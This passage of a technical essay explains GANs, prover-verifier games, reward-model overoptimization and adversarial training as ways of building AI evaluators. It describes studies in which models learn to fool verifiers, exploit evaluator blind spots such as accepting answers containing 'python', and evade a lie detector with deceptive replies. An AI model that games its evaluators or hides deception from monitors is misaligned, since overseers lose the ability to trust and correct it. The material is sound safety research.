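V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

With 90% heads, this comes to about −1.18. The lowest possible value is −log 4, or about −1.39, which the generator reaches only when it matches the data distribution exactly. At that point D* is 0.5 for every sample.

### Why a discriminator is not a safety gate

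The discriminator's score measures resemblance to the data. If 1% of the programs in a training set contain a security hole, a perfect generator also produces such programs 1% of the time, and the best discriminator gives them a score of 0.5, the same as the other programs. A harmless program of a kind that never appears in the data would score close to zero. Developers could remove the insecure programs before training, but they would need another evaluator to find them.

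Even where the data contain only safe examples, the discriminator's feedback trains the generator to produce outputs that pass for real data, and the discriminator becomes less accurate as the generator succeeds. In the coin example, the discriminator's best possible accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. A safety gate in the same position would be useless, because it would score every output 0.5 and have no basis for choosing which to reject. The gate has to keep recognizing harmful outputs even when they closely resemble harmless ones.

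This difference comes from how each system defines a correct verdict. In a GAN, a generated coin toss of heads counts as fake even though it is identical to a real one, so no discriminator can tell them apart. A command that deletes the wrong database is harmful however ordinary it looks, so an evaluator with enough ability and information could in principle catch it.

At the GAN's ideal end point, the generator produces each kind of sample as often as it appears in the data. Harmful samples that are rare in the data still appear in the output at the same rate, so reaching this point also gives no assurance about any single output.

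### Mode collapse and unstable training

Practical GANs may not reach that end point. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the networks have enough capacity, D reaches its optimum at every step, and each update makes a small improvement directly to the distribution. Real training instead adjusts a network's parameters, which the proof does not cover. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that there was no theoretical argument that GANs trained this way should or should not converge.

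Training can go wrong in the coin example if G changes too much between updates of D. With D fixed at 0.36 for heads and 0.83 for tails, G gets its highest score by producing tails every time. The best new discriminator then scores heads 1 and tails 0.33, so G does best by switching entirely to heads. The two networks can keep changing in response to each other in this way without ever settling at 50%.

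A generator that produces only tails is an extreme case of *mode collapse*, in which a GAN generates only a few of the kinds of sample in its training data. Goodfellow's tutorial attributes this to the order of the minimization and maximization. If G has to do well against the best discriminator, it must copy the whole distribution. If G only has to do well against the current discriminator, it can put all its outputs on whichever sample that discriminator rates most likely to be real. Ordinary training updates the two networks in turn or together and may behave like either case. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common; a generator may, for example, produce many images of the same dog from different angles.

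Each of those images may look real, so the fault is visible only across many samples. One remedy in the tutorial lets the discriminator compare each sample with a batch of others and penalize samples that are too alike.

Training can also fail when there is only one kind of sample to learn. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder et al., 2018) gives an example in which each network has a single parameter. The real data are always the number 0, the generator always outputs one number, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero. If the generator outputs 2, the discriminator learns to give lower numbers higher scores, which pushes the output down. When the output reaches 0, the line still slopes the same way, so the generator overshoots into negative numbers. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the output keeps swinging back and forth around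 0.

Later work has reduced both problems. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) penalizes steep slopes in the discriminator on both real and generated samples, which counters this kind of overshoot. It also has the discriminator compare each generated sample with a real one instead of scoring it alone. In a test with 1,000 kinds of image, a GAN with both penalties produced 693 of them using the classic objective and all 1,000 using the paired comparison. With the penalty on real samples only, training broke down under either objective. Huang and colleagues prove convergence only from a starting point already close to the solution, which they consider highly unlikely early in training.

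Even when training has settled and the discriminator can only guess, the generator may not have matched the data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, show that the generator's distribution can still be arbitrarily far from the data's by standard measures. The ideal result, in which the two match, assumes a discriminator that can compute any function and has unlimited data. A real discriminator has a limited number of parameters, and differences it cannot represent have no effect on training. For example, a discriminator that scores one toss at a time cannot distinguish a fair coin from a generator that strictly alternates heads and tails, although a fair coin often lands the same way twice in a row.

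Arora and colleagues also show that, with enough samples, a discriminator of limited size measures nearly the same distance on those samples as on the full distributions. A low distance is then unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, it may still mean only that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference. Similarly, a low alarm rate from a safety evaluator may mean that there are few problems or that the evaluator is too weak to detect them.

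### Using the discriminator after training

A trained discriminator can be worth keeping when the generator has not fully learned to imitate the data. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, use it to filter the finished generator's samples. The method relies on another consequence of the formula for D*:

D*(x) / (1 − D*(x)) = p_data(x) / p_g(x)

In the coin example, this ratio is 0.56 for heads and 5 for tails. The filter divides each ratio by the largest one, 5, and uses the result as the probability of keeping a sample. It therefore keeps every tails and 11% of the heads. Out of 100 generated tosses, it discards about 80 and keeps about ten heads and ten tails, which matches a fair coin.

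A gate that instead used a fixed threshold, and rejected every toss that scored below 0.5, would reject all the heads and leave only tails. Azadi and colleagues make the same point about thresholds in general, because samples that the generator produces too often should still appear sometimes. A safety gate, however, should block a harmful command every time, no matter how often the agent proposes it.

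The exact result needs a perfect discriminator and a generator that can produce everything in the data. Neither condition holds in practice, and the calculated acceptance probabilities can be far too low. In one test on images, the unadjusted method gave 98.9% of samples less than a one-in-10,000 chance of acceptance, so Azadi and colleagues added a constant that lets more through. On artificial data with 25 clusters of points, their practical version raised the share of samples close to a cluster from 70% to 90% without losing any clusters. On photographs, the rejected images were harder to identify as a particular kind of object.

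Other researchers have since developed more ways to reuse the discriminator, and *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists several. Reused this way, the discriminator does act as an evaluator while the generator is in use. But it still measures resemblance to the data, and it can help only to the extent that training fell short of its goal. If D were 0.5 everywhere, the filter would accept every sample.

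### A GAN-like loop against deception

An opponent that keeps improving can strengthen a discriminator, and one idea from an online forum would use the same loop to train a safety evaluator to detect deception. Developers would write tasks on which a deceptive answer earns a higher score than an honest one. The discriminator would learn to recognize deceptive answers from some of these tasks, perhaps with access to the generator's reasoning or internal parameters. The generator would train on other tasks, earning the task score minus a penalty whenever the discriminator detected deception. A steady supply of new tasks would keep the discriminator from memorizing the answers, and a third set, which neither network had seen in training, would measure progress.

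The generator could avoid the penalty by answering honestly or by deceiving in ways the discriminator misses. Suppose a deceptive answer earns ten extra points and detection subtracts 40. Deception then raises the generator's average score whenever the discriminator catches fewer than a quarter of the deceptive answers. Larger penalties lower this threshold, but they also increase the reward for learning to avoid detection. Whether the loop produces honesty depends on which network improves faster, and the proposal included no experiment that might show which one does.

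Unlike a GAN, the loop needs someone who knows which answers are deceptive. The unseen tasks could show whether the discriminator had generalized beyond its training examples, but only for the kinds of deception the developers had thought to include.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a form of joint training at OpenAI, based on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. A large language model, the *prover*, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

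Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has an ideal equilibrium, in which the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover, all of which are correct, and rejects every wrong solution from a sneaky one. At a GAN's equilibrium, by contrast, the discriminator can only guess. The sneaky prover can't succeed the way a GAN's generator does, because a solution that matches correct ones by being correct doesn't earn the sneaky reward. However, the proof assumes that the provers can represent any function, and nothing guarantees that training real networks will find such an equilibrium.

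In each round of the experiment, the researchers first trained a fresh copy of the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, drawn from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a fresh copy of the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The prover and the verifier were trained on separate halves of the problems. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

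With each round, the sneaky prover generally needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as correct ones. The researchers also tested the verifiers against new provers trained only in the sneaky role. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack for 8,000 steps if they had trained beyond the initial round. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues call these tests far from complete, and the results show only that the attacks took more training.

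A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. If so, shared blind spots let accidental errors through and also help a generator trained to exploit the verifier's errors. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute also failed, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions.

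The result also depended on how the provers were rewarded. One variant rewarded being correct in the helpful role, or wrong in the sneaky one, more than convincing the verifier. In that variant, the sneaky prover did not become consistently slower at fooling the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier recognize the role without checking the mathematics. Such a verifier would have resembled a GAN's discriminator, which identifies where a sample came from.

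### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. They gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. Over successive rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately.

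People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its mistakes grew subtler. An early wrong solution might contain several obvious errors, while a later one might have a single mistake in translating the problem into an equation. The researchers describe the pilot study behind this result as potentially flawed. If the result holds, the training that makes good solutions easier to check also produces a model that is better at misleading people. Developers would have to keep that model out of use or reserve it for testing evaluators.

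The helpful prover also solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with about 80% for the prover trained only on correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax* and suggest avoiding it by using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for accuracy, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it writes an argument for a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the correct one to avoid.

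| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy but also repeated the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation is an argument for that wrong answer, and safety depends on the verifier rejecting it. Kim and Lee therefore penalize the translator for making a wrong answer unusually convincing.

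Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, although the translations generally became shorter and better structured. The comparison with the original game may also overstate the benefit of separating the two tasks, because their prover for that game had no room to reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The models were small and already old by 2026, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

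All these games need *ground truth*, a trusted record of which outputs are right. A GAN's training program can label samples automatically because it tracks which ones it generated. A prover-verifier game needs a known answer to every training problem, both to correct the verifier and to decide whether to reward the prover. This is easy in arithmetic, where a program can compare the final answers. To train an evaluator for a coding agent in the same way, developers would need equally reliable labels for whether each command went beyond what the user had authorized. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on problems with known answers might remain checkable on problems without them, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

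## What happens when a generator is trained to satisfy a fixed evaluator

In a GAN or a prover-verifier game, the evaluator keeps learning as the generator changes. Developers of language models often train an evaluator once, fix its parameters, and then train the generator to score well with it. Training then favours any outputs that the evaluator overrates, even if it judges ordinary outputs accurately. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it *overoptimization* when further training raises the score but makes the outputs worse.

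### A blind spot that grows

Suppose a generator produces three types of output, and the evaluator gives each type a fixed score.

| Type of output | Share before training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.900 | 1.0 |
| Detectably bad | 0.099 | 0 |
| Undetectably bad | 0.001 | 1.2 |

The evaluator is useful at this stage because it gives 99% of the bad outputs a low score. Now let training multiply each share by exp(score × t), where t is the amount of training, and rescale the shares to add up to 100%.

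| t | Good | Detectably bad | Undetectably bad | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 94.3% | about 0 | 5.7% | 1.01 |
| 34 | 50% | about 0 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 50 | 3.9% | about 0 | 96.1% | 1.19 |

Undetectably bad outputs become as common as good ones when 0.001 × exp(1.2t) = 0.900 × exp(t), which gives t = ln(900) / 0.2, or about 34. The share of good outputs peaks much earlier, at around t = 5. The average score rises both before and after this peak, so it doesn't show when the share of good outputs starts to fall. It keeps rising because training always moves the shares towards types that score above the current average.

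The evaluator gets worse as a gate even while training still improves the generator. Suppose the gate accepts any output that scores above 0.5. Its miss rate, the share of bad outputs it accepts, rises from 1% before training to 80% at t = 5, because it can't detect most of the remaining bad outputs. Bad outputs fall from 10% of all outputs to less than 0.4%, but the share of all outputs that are bad and pass the gate triples, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

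The undetectably bad outputs take over only because they score 0.2 more than good ones. If they scored 1.0, the same as good outputs, their share would never exceed about 0.11%. Making them rarer helps much less than removing this advantage. If they started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the crossover would move only from t = 34 to about t = 69. A test on a few thousand outputs would almost certainly miss a blind spot that rare.

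Real training is less exact, because a generator can't learn from an output it has never produced. At 256 outputs per training step, an output with a one-in-a-million chance would first appear after about 3,900 steps on average, and a shorter run might never produce it.

The exponential rule comes from a standard way of training language models that rewards the generator for its score and penalizes it for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original distributions of outputs. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score × t), where t is larger when the penalty is weaker. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same formula as an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

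### From retries to reinforcement learning

Retrying after a rejection puts the least pressure on the evaluator. In the example, retrying until the gate accepts an output removes the detectably bad ones. The share of undetectably bad outputs rises to 0.11% and stays there, because the gate treats scores of 1.0 and 1.2 alike. The pressure is greater if the generator is told why each attempt failed and uses that to change the next one.

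Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates, is stronger because it uses the score itself. In the example, an undetectably bad output is selected whenever the candidates include one. This happens 1.6% of the time with 16 candidates, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

If no two outputs have the same score, the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones is

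log n − (n − 1)/n

where the logarithm is natural. To see why, rank everything the generator could produce from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). Selection makes an output of rank u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs is the formula above. The divergence is 1.8 for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so it grows slowly even when n grows quickly.

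Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n, because each step starts from the generator that the previous step produced. Best-of-n needs about a million candidates each time to find a one-in-a-million output. Reinforcement learning needs to sample such an output only a few times before training can make it common. A short training run may still change the outputs less than choosing the best of 60,000 would, so the order from retries to reinforcement learning ranks the methods by how far each can go.

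### Measuring overoptimization

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The evaluators were *reward models*, which developers train on pairs of outputs to predict which one people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimized GPT-3 models against them.

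As optimization increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and fall beyond that. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

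Making the reward model larger or training it on more data raised the gold score that optimization could reach. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A generator with 6 billion parameters did not exploit its evaluator more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. However, this comparison covered only two GPT-3 models, so it is weak evidence about today's generators.

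Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimization. Some changes to a generator's outputs increase the divergence without affecting the score, while a small, targeted change can affect the score a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal scores from the smaller reward model, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

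Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a generator directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning fitted them too, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. The paper also tested a correction for a known bias towards long answers, but the correction did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

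Gao and colleagues could not find a clear formula for how the amount of training data changes the curve. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most that optimization can add to average quality is

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator, and p is the fraction of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and training gives the evaluator no information about any others. It can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant output from those 2M. The expected maximum of a sample from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the sample size.

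If every output were relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit on the gain by only 38%, from 3.9 standard deviations to 5.4. The generator's allowed divergence from its original behaviour should also grow only with the logarithm of the data. The generator can diverge further, but the evaluator has no information that could make doing so worthwhile.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each evaluator, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest evaluators, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The evidence that returns to data diminish sharply is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact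 formula. They selected or reweighted existing outputs and did not train a generator, and their theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance. Collecting new comparisons where the generator has begun to exploit the evaluator might work better.

### Random errors and systematic errors

An evaluator's errors do much more damage if the generator can learn what causes them. Suppose an evaluator reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, instead of 1 and 0. The gap is smaller, so the generator needs more examples to learn from, but correct answers still earn more. Wrong answers pass only by chance, so the generator can't learn from them how to make other wrong answers pass.

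If the evaluator instead accepts every answer that contains a certain word, the generator can learn to write the word.

Gao and colleagues work out a similar case for numerical scores. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality and half comes from selecting outputs with favorable noise. True quality would then never fall as the score rises. It did fall in their experiments, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

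*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of error directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. The models generated four answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. With a perfect evaluator, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added errors to the evaluator.

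| Error added to the evaluator | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

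When the evaluator accepted near misses, the model soon stopped learning. By about step 50, the evaluator was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program, followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with a range of three-token phrases. Common phrases that tended to appear in worse answers caused collapse, while those that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases linked to worse answers usually disappeared during training. This corrects the three-type example, in which even the rarest blind spot eventually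 takes over.

Systematic false alarms did much less harm, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the evaluator rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both then improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay. False alarms can still prevent learning if the model can't avoid them, for example if the evaluator rejects every answer on some topic.

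An evaluator's error rate before training did not predict the outcome. An evaluator that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides. Training against it still gave worse final results, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed answers steadily in one direction. The task was simple and the researchers designed the errors, so the experiment shows what systematic errors can do but not how often real evaluators make them.

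Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for patterns in the errors of real evaluators. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a widely used training method of the kind described above, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Averaging over a group should dampen an evaluator's errors, but only if they are independent. Xin had Qwen2.5-1.5B write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and scored them with programs that compare each answer with a reference. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.560. By a standard formula from survey sampling, the eight answers then carry as much information about the evaluator's errors as

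8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers that differed only in a unit or a percent sign, and much higher for fractions, square roots and intervals. A program that can't read one form of a fraction will tend to reject it every time.

Part of the correlation may come from differences in problem difficulty rather than from the evaluator. A model tends to get all its answers to an easy problem right and all its answers to a hard one wrong, and Xin did not separate this effect from that of shared answer formats. People labelled only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 answers, and the correlation does not use those labels.

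Xin also ran no training, and correlated errors within a group don't necessarily teach a model anything bad. If the evaluator wrongly rejects all eight answers in a group, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from them. The harm comes when only some answers in a group have a feature that fools the evaluator, because training then reinforces that feature. The study is a good reason not to assume that errors average out, but it doesn't show that a model would learn them.

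### Training with a lie detector

A generator could also learn to deceive people in ways that its evaluator misses, which is harder to identify than a wrong sum. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive reply denies any incident.

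The detector was a simple statistical classifier that read a language model's internal activity as the model processed a reply. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. Simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful reply at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so they preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector caught it. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting preferences.

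How often the trained model lied depended heavily on the detector's *hit rate*, the share of lies it caught. With GRPO, training against a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in 8% of its replies. When the detector caught only 57%, the model lied in 93% of its replies, and that detector almost always missed the lies. The model's rate of lying changed abruptly at a hit rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

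If the detector had been equally likely to catch any lie, lying should have stopped being more rewarding than telling the truth at a much lower hit rate. At a hit rate of h, the average value of a lie is 2 × (1 − h) − h, or 2 − 3h, which is greater than the truth's value of 1 only when h is below one third. But the models could learn which kinds of wording the detector missed and use those, so a hit rate measured on the original lies overstated the protection.

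The generators learned this without direct access to the detector, which was used only for labelling. From the labels, a reward model learned which replies were preferred, including lies the detector had missed. GRPO then trained the generator against that reward model. Generators trained with a more powerful reward model generally lied more at the same detector hit rate.

Models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) lied much less than those trained with GRPO. DPO learns from pairs of existing replies, while GRPO has the model generate its own replies and reinforces the ones that score well, so a GRPO model can try different lies and discover which ones work. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the DPO model lied in 15% of its replies, and that rate stayed below 25% at detection rates the researchers considered realistic.

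The strength of the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original, also affected how often it lied. With a hit rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. At the weakest settings, the replies followed a fixed template that began "[Responding with caution]". With a hit rate of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference.

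These thresholds come from one dataset and from fairly small models that their developers had already trained to be honest. Deception here meant directly contradicting information in the conversation, which is easier to define than misleading emphasis or omission. GPT-4o classified the final replies as deceptive or not, and its classifications matched people's 91% of the time. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn to evade a detector, but detectors tend to work better on larger models. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a hit rate of 90% is safe elsewhere.

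### Keeping an evaluator useful

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one evaluator out of training to check whether the generator has adapted to the others. In the three-type example at t = 34, the average score is at its highest so far, although half of the outputs are bad. A held-out evaluator that caught half of those bad outputs would reject a quarter of all outputs, which would be hard to overlook. If it had the same blind spot as the first evaluator, it would reject nothing, so the two need to miss different things.

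To hold an evaluator out, developers have to keep it from influencing the training data as well as the reward. The lie detector's blind spots reached the generator through labels, and they could also do so through a filter on the training data. Developers also put some pressure on a held-out evaluator if they train ten versions of a generator and release the one that raises the fewest alarms, which is best-of-n selection with n = 10. The drawback of holding an evaluator out is that developers can't use what may be the best available evaluator to improve the generator. When it raises an alarm, they have to find the cause or return to an earlier version, because training the generator to avoid the alarm would end the evaluator's independence.

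Developers can also withhold a model's *chain of thought* from the evaluators used in training. Many models write out this reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. Penalizing bad reasoning can make the chain of thought less informative without improving the model's behaviour. In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI therefore advised that automated graders should not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover training, not deployment, and also call for live monitoring of agents' actions. However, a grader without access to the reasoning can't penalize cheating that is apparent only there.

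OpenAI had not always kept to this practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the effects. OpenAI adds in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

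Another response is to refresh the evaluator by collecting the generator's newest outputs, having a trusted source label them, and training the evaluator on the ones it misjudged. This is a slower version of the joint training in a prover-verifier game. Each round requires new labels, and between rounds the generator again trains against a fixed evaluator.

Egashira and colleagues tried a related approach, occasionally replacing the flawed evaluator with a perfect one. Using the perfect evaluator once every ten steps prevented most of the damage in the cases that had levelled off too low. The "python" case still collapsed at that rate and needed the perfect evaluator every second step. In most cases, however, the models kept the habit that fooled the flawed evaluator and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed evaluator ended up accepting everything, so it would have been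 useless as a gate even though the models had become more accurate.

Limiting optimization pressure takes fewer resources. A developer can allow fewer retries, choose among fewer candidates, stop training early or strengthen the KL penalty, but each of these gives up some real improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty affected the true score in the same way as stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Cundy and Gleave's penalty worked because it kept the generator close to a model that was already honest. It would be less useful for a generator that was deceptive from the start, and they note that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties.

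Finally, a developer can accept the risk of training on a very accurate evaluator. In the lie-detector experiment, raising the hit rate from about 68% to 91% required raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. Every alarm went to an expensive reviewer, so ten times as many truthful replies needed checking. That may be acceptable if the result is an honest model. It is harder to show that the evaluator is accurate enough, because the hit rate is measured before training, on the lies in the test set, and the generator may learn to tell different ones.

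## How adversarial training differs

In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs that make it fail, so training includes a search for cases missing from a test set. The attacker searching for these inputs may be a person, a program or another model. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, which could mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice.

### The worst allowed input

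Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal into one formula:

min over θ: E[ max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as an image, y is its correct label, and θ denotes the model's parameters. The attacker changes the input by δ, chosen from the set S of allowed changes. L is the loss, which grows as the model does worse, and E is the average over the data.

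The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each input that most increases the loss. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts θ to keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, a program alters a batch of inputs, trains the model on the altered versions with their original labels, and repeats.

Someone has to define S, the set of allowed changes, before training starts. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each number in an image by no more than a small fixed amount, so that a person would still label the image the same way. If training brought the loss close to zero for every change in S, no allowed attack would fool the model on the training data. This guarantee would not cover a sticker placed over part of the image, because that change falls outside S.

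### A linear example

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Take an invented task in which each input has 1,001 numbers. The first is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. The other 1,000 are faint clues, each 0.02 for positive inputs and −0.02 for negative ones. If every weight is 1, a positive input scores

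1 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 21

An attacker who can change each number by at most 0.03 does the most damage by lowering them all by 0.03. This takes about 30 off the score and leaves it at −9, so the classifier outputs "negative".

With ten faint clues instead of 1,000, the same attack would only lower the score from 1.2 to 0.87. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) explains that the limit on each change doesn't depend on how many numbers the input has, but the combined effect of the changes on the score can grow in proportion to that count.

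*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the same weakness geometrically. The shortest change that brings an input to a linear classifier's boundary has length |w·x| / ‖w‖, where w·x is the score and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the example, this length is 21 / 31.6, or 0.66. Spread evenly over the input's 1,001 numbers, that is a change of only 0.021 to each.

Adversarial training would reduce the weights on the faint clues to zero, because a change of 0.03 can reverse each clue. The classifier would then rely on the first number, which the attacker can only lower from 1 to 0.97.

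This protection can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose the first number has the wrong sign in 5% of cases. Without an attacker, the original classifier gets those cases right because the faint clues outweigh the error. The hardened classifier gets them wrong, so its accuracy is 95% instead of 100% on ordinary inputs, but 95% instead of 0% under attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the *robustness-accuracy trade-off*.

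A short calculation gives the worst input for a linear classifier, but for a neural network a program has to search for it and may not find it. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept ending at similar losses. This suggested that the search was getting close to the worst case, but didn't prove it. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly labelled 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small photographs.

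### Which side developers keep

Like a GAN, adversarial training sets a minimization against a maximization. Developers keep a GAN's generator, which makes the inputs, but in adversarial training they keep the model that had to handle the attacker's inputs. The attacker may have nothing worth keeping, since in Mądry and colleagues' experiments it was a search procedure with no parameters of its own.

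When adversarial training succeeds, the defended model still gives the right answer on altered inputs, unlike a GAN's discriminator, which can only guess once its training succeeds. The defended model has a right answer to learn because an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

### Hostile text

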